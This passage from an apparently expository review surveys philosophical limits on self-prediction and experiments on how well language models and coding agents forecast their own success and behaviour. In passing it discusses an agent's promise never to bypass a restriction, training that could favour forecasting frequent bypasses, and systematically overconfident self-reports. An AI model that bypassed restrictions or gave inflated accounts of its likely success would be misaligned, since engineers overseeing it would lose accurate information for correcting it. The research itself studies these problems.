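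Even if Levi's conclusion were right, it would have only a limited effect on self-forecasts. It covers the options that someone is weighing now, and he accepts that people can assign probabilities to their own acts when they are not deliberating about them. A driver deciding whether to order a third drink can still ask how likely she would be to drive home afterwards. Similarly, when the engineer asks her agent before a job whether it will bypass a restriction, the agent has not yet met the restriction and is not yet deciding whether to bypass it.

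The engineer's question might prompt the agent to decide in advance, however. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that a decision also gives someone a view of her future, but this view rests on her reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely. In the paper's example, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She predicts that she will go, although she has not decided to. The agent's reply that it would never bypass a restriction could be the reverse, a decision with no evidence behind it. Whether such a decision would also be a promise is a separate question, but the engineer should not treat the reply as an estimate of how often bypasses happen.

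### The cost of working out an answer in advance

An agent that is neither contrary nor in the middle of deliberating could try to predict itself by simulating everything it will do. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that this approach has limits, starting from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Since a decision process may also run forever, no general method can determine, for every possible decision-maker, whether it will reach a decision, or which one.

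A deadline removes this problem. If no answer after T steps counts as "no", anyone can find out what a decision-maker will do by running it for T steps. Lloyd's second argument shows that no general method can always be at least as fast:

1. Number all the yes-or-no decision-makers that answer within T steps, and number the questions they could face.
2. Suppose that a method f can report, also within T steps, how any decision-maker answers any question.
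3. Build a decision-maker g. When it gets question number k, it uses f to find out how decision-maker k answers that question, and gives the opposite answer.
4. Since g answers within T steps too, it has a number on the list. Give it the question with that same number. It must then give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so f cannot exist.

This is the contrary agent again, but here it defeats the predictor's speed. A general method must sometimes take longer than the decision itself.

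The words "general" and "sometimes" limit the proof, which does not show that any particular decision takes a lot of computation to predict. Lloyd accepts that many decisions are predictable and that better methods can have lower and lower error rates. His wife, for example, knew what he would order for lunch without simulating his thoughts. For years they ate at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time, felt that anything was possible, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos.

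To simulate itself exactly, a coding agent would have to generate the same long series of commands and get the same responses from the files and servers. Repeated runs can end differently, so one simulated run would not give a probability. If the true success rate is about 50%, estimating it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 100 runs, and therefore about 100 times as much computation as the job. A single trial run on a copy of the login service might still be worthwhile if a mistake on the real one would be serious. Most forecasts have to use much less computation, so they rely on patterns such as how often the agent has fixed similar bugs. Such shortcuts are not always available, and models trained to predict their own outputs have done poorly when those outputs are long.

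### Forecasts that change what they predict

Many agents fall between the contrary agent and one that ignores forecasts, because they react only partly. MacKay gives the example of someone who reads a scientist's description of her breathing. The excitement of reading it may change her breathing, but the scientist can allow for this and write a description that will be accurate once she has read it.

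The same idea works for probabilities. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the true probability f(p). An accurate forecast must then satisfy

p = f(p).

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* calls a solution to this equation a fixed point. The engineer's agent might keep its forecast of success in its notes and run fewer tests when the forecast is high. If it forecasts p, its true chance of success might be f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. The accurate forecast satisfies p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p of about 0.53. If the agent rounds this to 53%, its true chance is 53.5%, which is close enough for any practical purpose.

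The agent could also find this number by trial and error. If it announces 0.8, its true chance of success is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 raises the chance to 0.6, announcing 0.6 lowers it to 0.5, and announcing 0.5 gives 0.55. These forecasts approach 0.53 because each step halves the remaining error. If the chance of success reacts more strongly to the forecast, the forecasts can fail to converge. With f(p) = 1 − p, an agent that starts at 0.8 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although 0.5 would have been correct.

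Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon in the same year used this approach to defend public forecasts in economics and politics. They required f to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. When the forecast is a single probability p, the true probability cannot be lower than the forecast at p = 0 or higher than it at p = 1. Because f is continuous, the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1.

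Scriven objects that real reactions sometimes jump. If some of a candidate's supporters switch sides as soon as a forecast shows her winning, her vote share drops suddenly when the forecast passes 50%, and there may be no correct forecast to publish. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

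The software around an AI agent can easily create a jump. Suppose it orders extra tests whenever the agent forecasts less than a 70% chance of success, and the agent succeeds 85% of the time with those tests and 60% without them. Any forecast below 70% is then too low, and any other forecast is too high. The agent can still give the engineer accurate information by stating both conditional probabilities.

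If a contrary agent acts whenever the forecast is below 50% and refrains otherwise, no forecast can be correct, because its chance of acting jumps from 100% to 0% when the forecast reaches 50%. But some contrary agents do have a correct forecast. Scriven suggests that an agent could defy even a statistical forecast. If told that it will choose from one half of its options r% of the time, the agent does so (100 − r)% of the time. But when r is 50, the forecast is correct.

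Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied the modern version of this problem, called performative prediction. A bank's model of who will repay a loan, for example, can affect who gets credit and on what terms, and so who repays. If the bank keeps retraining the model on the new data, the model settles down as long as people's reactions are weak enough, much as the agent's forecasts approached 0.53. Fine-tuning a model to predict itself can create a similar loop, since the training may change the behaviour the model is learning to predict.

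The equation can also have more than one solution. Suppose the agent gives up early and finishes 20% of its jobs when its forecast is below 50%, but keeps trying and finishes 90% when its forecast is higher. Forecasts of 20% and 90% would both be accurate, and whichever one the agent announced would determine how it behaved. A good record would show that its forecasts influence its actions, but not that it had discovered a fact about itself that was already true. Rewarding accuracy could also influence which forecast it makes, because its expected Brier score would be 0.09 if it announced 90% and 0.16 if it announced 20%. A system trained to minimise that score would learn to announce 90%. That suits the engineer here, but the same training would favour a forecast of frequent bypasses over one of occasional bypasses if forecasting frequent ones made the agent's behaviour more predictable.

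No agent can therefore forecast all its own acts perfectly, but giving useful probabilities is much easier. The thesis students knew their own forecasts and could not simulate the weeks ahead, yet their estimates were still informative. Only experiments can show how well language models forecast their own behaviour.

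## Experiments on whether models can predict their own success

Forecasts of success at a task are among the easiest self-forecasts to check, because a program, for example, either passes its tests or fails them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models of up to 52 billion parameters an extra output and trained it to predict P(IK), or "probability that I know", from the question alone. P(IK) is the chance that a model will answer a given question correctly, which they measured by sampling many answers and counting how many were right. After training on trivia, the models could partly tell which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions they would get right, but their probabilities on these new tasks were poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that the models might have learned how hard a question is in general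 rather than whether they knew the answer.

The engineer with the broken login service has no such extra output to read, so she has to ask her agent for a numerical estimate of its chance of success. Later experiments have tested the estimates that models give.

### Forecasts before starting a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks. To make the models careful, they warned in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a "very costly mistake". They also switched off hidden reasoning so that no model could solve the problem before forecasting. Every model was still overconfident, and newer and larger models did not generally forecast better. Among Claude models, however, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several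 of them had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models.

A more recent comparison also found less overconfidence in a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents that type commands to configure systems, repair code and process data. GLM-5.2, a strong model with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

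Even GLM-5.2's forecasts were not very informative. It solved 73% of its attempts on the easier set, and its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have had by predicting 73% every time. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. We would expect this if both forecasts reflected how routine the task looked. However, the forecasts do sometimes reflect a real difference between models. On another task, GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once.

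Unsolved mathematics is a much harder test, because a model cannot remember the answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model had to state its probability of settling each one, and could include only those it put at 50% or more. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks, with web search, computation and several copies running in parallel. The researchers removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but its forecasts implied about 54.

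| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Yet they ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% would have got four of the nine solutions with a fifth of the work. The model often mistook a promising first step for most of a proof. Solving the problem that it rated at 90% required proving a set of inequalities, which it could not do.

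The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and not all of those were independent, since the model solved three related problems with one argument and two more with a second. The gap of about 50 points may also be larger than it would have been if someone other than the model had picked the problems. A forecaster whose errors cancel out over all problems will still look overconfident on the ones they rate highest, because those include many that they overrated.

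### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's forecasts to improve as it works, because it learns about the task along the way. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 real software issues, with up to 70 tool calls (commands that the agent runs) for each issue. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually resolving the issue. The researchers told it in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

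Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. At first, the Sonnet models got better at distinguishing the issues they would resolve from those they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the first group. Later their confidence also rose gradually on the second group, and their AUROC, which measures this ability, fell below where it had started. For several of them, it recovered when the prompt asked them to reflect on the finished work. Only four of the ten models ranked issues significantly better after finishing than after the first call. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

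Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite pattern on 100 harder software tasks. Partway through each task, they showed the work so far to a second agent built on the same model and asked it how likely the first was to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, while GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 87% to 67%. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Their result may differ from Barkan's because of the models, the tasks, or the use of a second agent to make the forecast instead of the one doing the work. In both experiments, changes in confidence were not a reliable sign of whether the agent would succeed. Claude's forecasts fell slightly further on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

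Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts before the work began and after the agent had finished its patch (its changes to the code). The later judgement is still a forecast of success if nobody has run the tests, though it no longer predicts what the agent will do. The brackets below give 95% confidence intervals for most AUROC values.

| Model | Success rate | Mean forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
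|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model forecast a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the model raised its forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

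Telling models to search for bugs before giving a probability lowered their average forecasts by 13 to 15 points, but every model's average was still at least 20 points too high. Another patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. A model that had only checked whether the patch was correct gave it an 85% chance of working. The version told to search for bugs found that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

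For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug-finding prompt lowered forecasts by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 points on successful ones, so it barely improved the separation between good and bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues also reduced the model's overconfidence with Platt scaling, which uses past results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into ones that match observed success rates. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the bug-finding prompt cut it only to 0.30 and more than doubled the cost of each review. Platt scaling leaves the AUROC at 0.58, though, so the recalibrated forecasts would still be little help in choosing which patches to check.

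Searching for bugs lowered Gemini's forecasts by 18 points on failed patches and 5 points on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8 points. The larger drops on failed patches suggest that the search found some real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

Asking a second company's model would not have protected the engineer either. For 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt was more likely to succeed or fail, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

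Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found the same problem outside coding. The paper tested agents built on five models, mainly in simulated shopping and household tasks. Their stated confidence again exceeded their success rates and was more useful for ranking than as a probability. Matsnev also points out that a single confidence score may not show why an agent is unsure. The task may be hard, or the user may have forgotten to say what colour of shirt to buy. Asking for the two kinds of uncertainty separately made the agents better at recognising when they needed to ask the user for more detail.

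### Acting on confidence

An agent might state an inflated probability and still behave cautiously. To test this, Barkan and colleagues told models that they were software contractors and offered them nine contracts in a row, each for a Python task. The model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. All the earlier contracts stayed in its context.

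Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with a 50% chance of drawing from each group. On average, a model that accepted every contract would therefore break even, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. A model could do well by knowing only which tasks are hard for language models in general, with no special knowledge of itself.

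GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate as failures accumulated, and its expected profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its forecasts fell only slightly, and it got no better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, so its profits rose because it turned down more work. None of the models fully corrected its overconfidence, and their average forecasts for the ninth contract were still above 50%.

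The decisions were nevertheless roughly rational given these forecasts. A rational contractor accepts a job when its chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on how much money it already has. Thresholds of this kind accounted for nearly all the models' decisions. Someone who cared only about average profit would set the threshold at 50%, but the models set theirs higher, which is a sign of risk aversion. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars, a threshold t satisfies

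t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

With a threshold of 70%, for example, gaining a dollar is worth only 3/7 as much as avoiding the loss of one. This caution partly offset the overconfidence, but the models still accepted contracts they would have declined if their forecasts had been accurate.

Barkan and colleagues take the match between forecasts and decisions as some evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But the prompt asked for a numerical forecast and then a decision in a single line, so each model may have chosen whatever was consistent with the number it had just written.

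Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by having models make a choice instead of asking them for a number. The method comes from animal research in which an animal can skip a test when it is uncertain. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first sees how often a teammate answers difficult questions correctly. For each question after that, it can answer or pass the question to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions that it got wrong in an earlier test.

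Models can also use a question's subject or length to guess how hard it is. Ackerman controlled for such cues and measured how well a model's earlier success on a question still predicted its decision to answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlations were often statistically significant but weak, the highest being 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For some models, Ackerman could also measure how evenly they had spread their probabilities over the possible answers in the earlier test. This spread predicted their decisions better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that the models have some internal signal of confidence but use it poorly.

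Some models also rarely passed a question to a teammate, even one with a perfect record. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever made its team more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

A model could predict that it will be right without being able to predict its answer. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests the second ability by showing a model a question it has already answered, telling it that its answer was wrong, and asking for a different one. The model can't see its old answer, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Since a small change in wording also changes some answers, Ackerman compares the result with a neutral version, telling the model that its earlier response was lost in transmission.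 The score is the increase in the rate of changed answers over the neutral version, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

No model did much better than that. Some models may also have succeeded without predicting themselves, for example by choosing an implausible option or answering more randomly. Ackerman examined a dozen models more closely, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that these alternatives didn't explain.

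### Estimates of general ability

Models can also underestimate themselves. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a similar score to Haiku 5.5, a lower-tier Claude model. These are quick results, published on 5 December 2026, but they fit the same post's finding that, when their developer hadn't told them, models from OpenAI and Anthropic could identify their family but not their version or size.

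Variengien also let models browse the web and run code to test themselves. The models barely changed their estimates, and when they did, it was mostly because they had worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be a later model. Variengien suggests that models' self-assessments may be based more on training text about older AI systems than on evidence from their own behaviour.

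This does not contradict the evidence of overconfidence, because an ability score and a forecast for a particular task are different quantities. A simple model from educational testing gives the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Suppose an AI agent has an ability of 2 and faces a task with a difficulty of 3. Its true chance of success is about 27%. If it estimates its ability at 1 and the difficulty at 0, it will forecast 73%. It is badly overconfident even though it underestimated its ability, because it underestimated the difficulty by more. A coding agent could easily make this mistake if a bug report looks simple but the hidden tests cover cases the report doesn't mention.

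The experiments also used different models, so they don't show that any one model makes both errors. But if an agent describes its abilities modestly, an engineer still can't assume that its forecast for her login service is modest too.

### Training models to forecast better

Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence during training. Damani and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 that does this for single answers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extended the idea to agents that need many steps to finish a task. At each step, the agent states a confidence c that it will eventually succeed. When the task is over, the outcome Y is 1 for success or 0 for failure, and each step earns a reward of

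1 − (c − Y)².

The reward is one minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the agent's forecast c and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average if it honestly forecasts 30%, and 0.54 if it forecasts 80%. Hathidara's live training also rewards completing the task, because an agent rewarded only for its forecasts could earn a perfect score by failing every time and forecasting 0%.

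Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a text simulation of household tasks, with six attempts at each task. Training cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. Four versions of the reward raised the AUROC of its early forecasts by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that learned only to state its confidence in the right format. Hathidara trained each version only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

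Training on recorded runs seemed to produce larger gains, with AUROC rising from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. But some of this gain came from how far the agent had got. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. When those two factors were controlled for, the trained model's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

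Hathidara also separated two kinds of discrimination that a single AUROC combines. The first is telling which tasks the agent is likely to fail, which the trained agent could do from its first step. The second is telling which attempts at the same task will succeed, and the agent improved much less at this. An outside observer could probably learn to recognise the harder tasks from the same record of successes and failures. Telling which attempts will succeed would be more useful to someone watching a particular job, but random variation between runs may limit its accuracy more.

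## Experiments on whether a model predicts itself better than others can

A model that correctly forecasts which tasks it will fail may only be estimating how hard the tasks are, which another model could also do. To test whether a model has information about itself that others can't get from the same evidence, researchers compare its self-forecasts with another model's predictions of it. Binder and colleagues turned this comparison, which they call cross-prediction, into a general test.

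### Training two models on the same facts

A model can answer "What would you reply to this prompt?" just by replying to the prompt. Binder and colleagues therefore asked about a property of the reply, such as its second character, or whether it would favour the option that makes more money. The test has six steps:

1. Run a model on many prompts at a temperature of zero and record the chosen properties of its answers.
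2. Fine-tune the model on 30,000 questions about these facts, which gives a model called M1.
3. Fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of facts about M1. Because step 2 slightly changes how the first model behaves, these facts come from M1's new answers, which should help M2 a little.
4. Ask both models to predict M1's behaviour on kinds of task that neither saw in training. A model that practised on the second character of Wikipedia completions might have to predict the second character of the next animal in a list.
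5. Run M1 to see who was right, and compare both scores with a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question.
6. Swap the two models' roles and repeat.

If M1 relied only on what its training data taught it about its own behaviour, M2 should predict that behaviour about as well, since it was trained on equivalent data.

Before training, the models did little better than the baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. The table compares how well GPT-4o and Llama 70B predicted themselves and each other.

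| Whose answers | Predicted by Llama 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Llama and GPT-4o were each better than the other at predicting their own answers, so Llama's advantage on itself can't be explained simply by it being the better forecaster or by its answers being easier to predict. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points.

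Self-trained models could also predict how often they would give different answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer will be "a". On lists of animals, self-training cut the average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so it could not have learned the other frequencies directly from them.

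In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. None of these examples asked the model about itself. On other prompts where this training had changed its answers, its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

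*Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that as Qwen3-8B's behaviour changed during training, its explanations followed its current behaviour if at least about 70% of the explanations it was learning from were true of that behaviour. At 60% or less, the model's explanations matched neither its current nor its original behaviour. A developer could therefore train a model to describe itself from slightly outdated records, but not from badly outdated ones.

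### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally compute that it would write "Fuji" and then find the "u", all within a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers to produce one token). This would explain why GPT-4o's forecasts shifted along with its behaviour, since a changed network would simulate the changed answer. The idea is speculative because these experiments measured only the models' outputs.

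This explanation is also consistent with what the models failed to predict. Even after training, they could not beat the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. Writing a review takes hundreds of forward passes, each depending on the words before it, so the model cannot reproduce them all in a single pass. GPT-4o failed to beat the baseline even when predicting the third word of its output.

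The training also did not carry over to most other kinds of self-knowledge. The models improved on one related task in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark that tests how well models answer questions about themselves and their circumstances, but they did not improve consistently on the rest. They also did not get better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

The result most relevant to someone supervising an AI system concerns whether a model gives way to pressure. The researchers trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%. The behaviour was fairly predictable, but Llama had no advantage in predicting it. An engineer worried about this weakness could do just as well by training another model to predict it.

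Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but they do not count it as introspection in their strong sense. A person can find out whether a joke will make her laugh by telling it to herself, without observing how her sense of humour works. A model could likewise run its usual process for answering and read off the result without representing that process as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly concludes that models predict themselves better than others do, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this does not require explicit awareness of how they process information.

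### Controlling for similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised a different objection, that every model is more similar to itself than to any other model. If a model, when asked what it would write, just picks the word that seems to fit best, it will predict itself well, but it will predict a very similar model about equally well. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot rule out this explanation.

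The 21 open models in Song and colleagues' study included some that differed only in the random numbers that set their initial parameters. The researchers measured each model's preferences in two ways. The direct method used pairs of sentences that were nearly identical except that only one was grammatical, and calculated

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each sentence. The second method was to ask the model which sentence was better English and measure how strongly it favoured one answer. For every pair of models A and B, the researchers then calculated how well A's stated preferences matched B's direct ones. If A can introspect, its statements should match its own probabilities better than they match B's, and by more than the similarity between A and B would explain.

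Within a single model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Models that were more alike predicted each other somewhat better, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. The result was the same when models chose between two possible next words in ordinary text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. Introspection should have been easiest to detect in the nonsense, where no right answer would make all the models agree.

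These results do not directly contradict Binder's. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning, so the training could have created the ability. Song and colleagues also accept that other models, such as larger closed ones, might do better. Another limitation is that the question "Which sentence is better English?" is about English, so a model that answers it from a grammar rule instead of its own probabilities has not really made a bad self-forecast. Their later experiment avoided this problem by asking models about their own sampling temperature, and it found no advantage either.

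Similarity between models can also hide a model's advantage in predicting itself. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested how well a model's internal activity predicts whether its answers are correct. Across three models and five datasets, another model's activity predicted this almost as well. But models often fail on the same questions, so signs that the second model would fail could also predict that the first would. The paper therefore also tested questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails.

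### Predicting the effect of an edit

Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of self-forecasts, using nine types of question. Some asked whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer, some which part of a prompt mattered most, and others how often a certain feature would appear in its output. For a forecast r of a true rate g, the score is

1 − (r − g)².

In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a program that measures how deeply brackets are nested. It forecast a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, because it expected to use the one that returns a maximum. Only one of its five programs did so, a rate of 20%, so its score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score at least 0.75. Five programs are too few to measure the true rate precisely, but if it had been 92%, the chance that one or none of the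 five programs would make such a call was only about 1 in 5,000.

Zeng and colleagues calculate a skill score by subtracting the dummy predictor's score from the model's. For rates, the dummy predictor always gives the model's average. If that average were 30% over many prompts, the dummy predictor would score 0.99 on this example and Claude's skill would be −0.51. A skill of zero means the model predicts no better than the overall frequencies do, and the maximum is 1. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of 18 models, at only 0.147. Models that were more capable overall did not consistently rank higher.

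A wrong self-forecast can sound reasonable, as one arithmetic problem given to GPT-5.5 shows. The problem asks for the combined weight of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs two pounds less than four times Grace's weight. Alex therefore weighs 498 pounds, and the total is 623. A misleading note gave Alex's recorded weight as 497. GPT-5.5 forecast that it would still calculate Alex's weight from the stated relationship, but it usually treated the note as a correction and answered 622.

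Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also made this forecast. Gemini answered 622 in all ten trials, but Claude did so in only three, so Claude's forecast counted as correct. All three models had described what a careful solver would do, and Claude happened to behave more like one, so its correct forecast is poor evidence that it knew anything specific about itself.

In another question, Claude saw a jigsaw problem that included an instruction to give a smaller answer than it had calculated. Claude predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer more than any other edit would. But it had ignored the instruction in every trial, and its answer depended instead on the request to give the time in hours.

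Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train three small open models to report their behaviour more accurately. Another AI model proposed edits to prompts from about 100 public datasets, and the researchers ran each model to see which edits changed its answers. Training on all the question types improved the average skill of all three models. The gains often carried over, though unevenly, to question types a model had not trained on. Training instead on long simulated conversations helped Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but made Qwen3-8B worse on the main benchmark.

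Models did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models could. After training, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, probably because Qwen was the stronger model. Qwen and GPT-OSS did have an advantage in predicting how likely an edit was to change their own answers. Accuracy therefore seems to have depended at least as much on a model's general ability as on whether it was predicting itself.

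Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a similar test on behaviour that occurs in ordinary use. They had an AI investigator find odd responses to real users' prompts and edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, a function called randomNum(max, min) did not return numbers between min and max, and Gemma-3-27B misread it in 26 of 30 trials. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the error in only one of 30 trials.

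The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. After this training, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In a separate comparison, models trained on their own behaviour came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. Blandfort and Pawar also found that another model made better use of a model's record than the model itself did.

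### Predicting the outcome of one's own reasoning

Naphade and colleagues distinguish between what a model can know about its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its next words, and what it can know about the parameters and internal activity that produce them. They tested only knowledge of the policy, which they divide into three kinds:

- Short-term introspection predicts the next few words, as in their k-th word task.
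- Long-term introspection predicts where a long output will end up, such as which side of an ethical dilemma the model will choose after reasoning.
- Inverse introspection works backwards from an output to the prompt that probably produced it. In one version, a model writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Naphade and colleagues found that, without any fine-tuning, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). This result is more positive than the one Binder and colleagues obtained before training. But Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, so the advantage may come from each model projecting its own preferences onto whichever model it predicts.

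The dilemma task is the closest of these to forecasting a real decision. Besides the probabilities p that a model gave the two actions after reasoning, and its forecast p′ of them, the researchers recorded its immediate answer p\*, given without reasoning. They measured how far p′ and p\* were from p using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero when p and q are identical. For example, suppose that a model gives the first action 80% after reasoning, had forecast 70%, and would have given it 40% immediately. The divergence is then about 0.03 for the forecast and 0.33 for the immediate answer, so the forecast was much closer.

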